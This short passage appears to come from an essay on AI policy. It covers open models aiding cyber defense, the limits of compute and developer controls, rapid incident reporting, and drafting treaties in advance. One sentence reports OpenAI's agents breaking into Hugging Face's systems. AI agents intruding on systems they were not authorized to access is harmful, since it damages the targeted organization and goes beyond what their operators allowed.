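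Open models can help defenders too. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used the open model GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a break-in by OpenAI's agents. In a The Next Web article, Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a criminal group can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

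Controls on hardware and leading developers mostly affect when a new capability first appears, while preparation limits the harm once others have it. On the 2026 evidence, rules for a few developers can delay the spread of a dangerous capability by months but probably can't contain it unless they also cover the companies that release open weights. Even a short delay helps if developers share what they know. A report within 72 hours, as New York will require, leaves nearly all of a four-month lag for repairs.

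Four months is far too short to negotiate a treaty, but governments could write one in advance. Chatham House points to the Kigali Amendment on HFCs, for which the United States had a full draft ready years before other governments were willing to agree.
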